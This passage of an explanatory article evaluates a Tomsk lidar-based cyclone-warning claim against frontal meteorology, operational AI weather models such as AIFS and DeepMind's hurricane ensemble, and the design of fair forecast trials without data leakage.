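Татар-информ mentions dangerous cyclones but doesn't say which type. The cyclones that cross Siberia are mid-latitude cyclones, which draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air and usually have fronts. Tropical cyclones, which can't reach Tomsk because it is too far north and inland, draw their energy from warm seas and have no fronts. Much of their high cloud flows outwards from thunderstorms near the centre.

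At the warm front of a mid-latitude cyclone, warm air rises over colder air, cools and forms cloud. The highest cloud, cirrus, extends farthest ahead of the front, so an observer on the ground typically sees cirrus first, then a thin veil of ice cloud, then thicker and lower cloud, and finally rain or snow.

The slope of the front determines how much warning the cirrus gives. If the boundary rises 1 km for every 100 km ahead of the front (a typical order of magnitude), cirrus at 9 km appears about 900 km ahead. *Оценка динамики атмосферы* (Rezvov, Krinitsky and Gavrikov, 2025) gives typical speeds of 40 to 70 km per hour for large cyclones. At those speeds, the front would arrive 13 to 22 hours after the first cirrus.

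Warnings based on cirrus alone would also produce many false alarms, because cirrus can form without a cyclone nearby. About 42% of the lidar series in the Tomsk archive contain high-level clouds. If a cyclone followed 15% of all series within a day, and high cloud was present before 90% of those cyclones (both illustrative figures), the chance of a cyclone after a series with high cloud would be 0.15 × 0.9 / 0.42, or about 32%. About two in three warnings would then be false. Tracking how the cloud thickens and descends should reduce the share of false warnings.

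Weather services have earlier and clearer evidence of an approaching cyclone than cirrus clouds. Large cyclones are 500 to more than 2,500 km across, so they affect pressure and wind at many stations, and satellites show their cloud bands. A barometer in Omsk, about 750 km west of Tomsk, would register an eastward-moving cyclone 11 to 19 hours before it reached Tomsk, which is about as much notice as the cirrus gives. Forecast models combine such observations and can predict a cyclone days ahead, sometimes before it has formed.

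A single vertical lidar could still help check the timing of a forecast. With the slope and speeds above, the cloud base over Tomsk would descend by 400 to 700 metres an hour, which the lidar could easily measure over a few hours. If cirrus arrived four hours earlier than forecast and descended faster, a forecaster might suspect that the front would also arrive early. The lidar would add the most where measurements are difficult from satellites, such as the height of thin cirrus. The value of crystal orientation is less clear, because the group hasn't compared specular areas with the distance to a front.

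### AI forecasting in late 2026

A new method now has to compete with machine-learning models that are already in daily use. ECMWF introduced AIFS in February 2025 and its ensemble version that July. Haiden and Chevallier report that the two models' errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% lower than those of the centre's physical model. For rain and snow, this extends the useful forecast by half a day to a day. The second version of AIFS, in service since May 2026, also forecasts waves and snow cover, and its errors in wave height are about 10% lower than those of the upgraded physical model. In December ECMWF announced experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead, which Snell (2026) describes in *AIFS-SUBS*.

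The US weather agency NOAA has had similar results. Its AI ensemble gives useful forecasts about a day further ahead than its physical ensemble, and a combination of the two is better than either, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. A combination can help partly because the two kinds of model make different errors, as a hurricane forecaster explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

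Learned models have been especially good at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones. *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that Google DeepMind's ensemble average was slightly more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead in the 2025 Atlantic season. It was leading again in September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October it correctly predicted from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted landfall in Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* by Meszaros (2026).

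Some of these models have had more trouble predicting storm strength. AIFS locates tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's physical model but tends to predict them to be too weak, and NOAA (2025) found a similar trade-off in its own AI model. The hurricane results are also of little use for judging forecasts in Siberia, because Cangialosi and colleagues exclude storms that are no longer tropical.

### Two more specific announcements

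In June 2026 the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology announced an AI model of Arctic winds that is easier to evaluate than the Tomsk method. According to TASS, it turns ERA5 data on a 31 km grid into winds on a 6 km grid and calculates a year of wind fields in 10 minutes, while the physical model WRF takes about 10 hours. TASS also reported that the developers trained the model on data from 2015–2021 and tested it on data from 2022 and 2023.

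The related 2025 paper by Rezvov, Krinitsky and Gavrikov describes downscaling, which adds detail to weather that is already known, although the news agency calls it prediction. Their network receives ERA5 winds, temperatures and pressure for a given hour and returns higher-resolution winds for the same hour. It found almost as many small vortices as the WRF model, with a difference of less than 3%. To forecast a storm, a user would have to give the network the output of a forecast model instead of ERA5. The Tomsk cloud models have the same limitation, but Rezvov's Moscow group has published a speed comparison and a comparison with a baseline, simple interpolation.

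China presented AI models for its Fengyun weather satellites on 29 October 2026. According to a China Meteorological Administration statement relayed by Xinhua, one model uses the previous two hours of Fengyun-4 observations to predict how clouds will develop and where severe convection may occur, and can give warnings four hours ahead. Another analyses typhoon images every 15 minutes and writes a description in 27 seconds. The Tomsk announcement doesn't specify the input, hazard or lead time for its cyclone warnings. The Chinese report specifies all three for convection but gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so it doesn't establish how good the warnings are.

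### Testing without hindsight

A model that reconstructs past weather from ERA5 may do much worse in real time. ECMWF publishes ERA5 data with a delay of several days, which is too long for a warning. Some ERA5 values also reflect measurements made up to 12 hours later, because ECMWF combines 12 hours of observations at a time. A model that uses those values to predict the weather six hours ahead may indirectly use measurements from the period it is supposed to predict.

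Hurricane forecasters already face this problem when they compare their forecasts with a simple statistical model based on a storm's recent movement and the typical behaviour of past storms. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that the model's errors are substantially smaller when it uses storm positions refined after the event, so forecasters give it only the data available at the time. They also account for when each forecast becomes available. For example, the American global model's noon run finishes about an hour after the official forecast, too late to inform it.

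### A fair trial

To test the Tomsk method, a weather service could run the same forecasts with and without it. The starting times and all other data would have to be identical, because differences in data can reverse the result. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the second version of AIFS appeared worse than the first in the Arctic when the two used different analyses, but better when they used the same one.

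The trial should cover complete seasons later than any data used for training or tuning, preferably including at least two winters. If the Tomsk component used weather data up to 2023, the test period could begin in 2024. But ECMWF says it tuned the second AIFS ensemble on data up to 2024, so a trial with that system would have to start in 2025 or later.

The service could score the forecasts as follows:

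| Forecast | Compare with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High cloud | Satellites and lidars not used in the forecast | Detection rate, false-alarm rate and height error |
| Temperature | Weather stations and radiosondes | Root-mean-square error |
| Storm track | Observed position of the cyclone's centre | Distance in kilometres |
| Warning time | Start of dangerous wind, rain or snow | Hours of notice at the same false-alarm rate |

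Warning times are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, because any service can warn earlier by issuing more warnings. Measured accuracy also depends on the reference data. ECMWF found that its AI ensemble sometimes appeared less accurate than the physical ensemble early in a forecast when scored against the physical model's own analyses, but not when scored against station and radiosonde observations.

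For each error in the table, the service could calculate the improvement with the formula that Cangialosi and colleagues use for skill:

s = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_b is the error without the new component and e_f is the error with it. If the average error in a cyclone's position fell from 100 to 98 km, the improvement would be 2%. If the improvement varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an illustrative figure), it would take about 400 independent cases for an average gain of 2% to be twice its statistical uncertainty. The Tomsk archive has grown by about 230 series a year, so collecting 400 series would take almost two years. A trial of the lidar's contribution would take much longer, because not every series comes from a different day or is followed by a cyclone.

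The service should also score the forecasts made when the lidar wasn't running. Otherwise the trial would leave out most of the bad weather in which warnings matter.

### Environmental monitoring

A claim about environmental monitoring also needs to specify the pollutant, the location, how far ahead the forecast extends and how accurate it is compared with air-quality stations. ECMWF already checks its physical model's forecasts of nitrogen dioxide, ozone and fine particles. In October 2026 it also introduced experimental 10-day AI forecasts of aerosols and reactive gases (Snell, 2026, *ECMWF introduces AIFS-COMPO, a new AI system for atmospheric composition forecasting*).

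The Tomsk lidar is poorly suited to monitoring the air people breathe, because its shutters suppress light from the lowest 3 km. It might detect smoke or volcanic ash higher up, but the group would have to show that it can distinguish them from thin cloud. Satellite data could cover a wider area, though the September announcement doesn't name any pollutant the method can measure.
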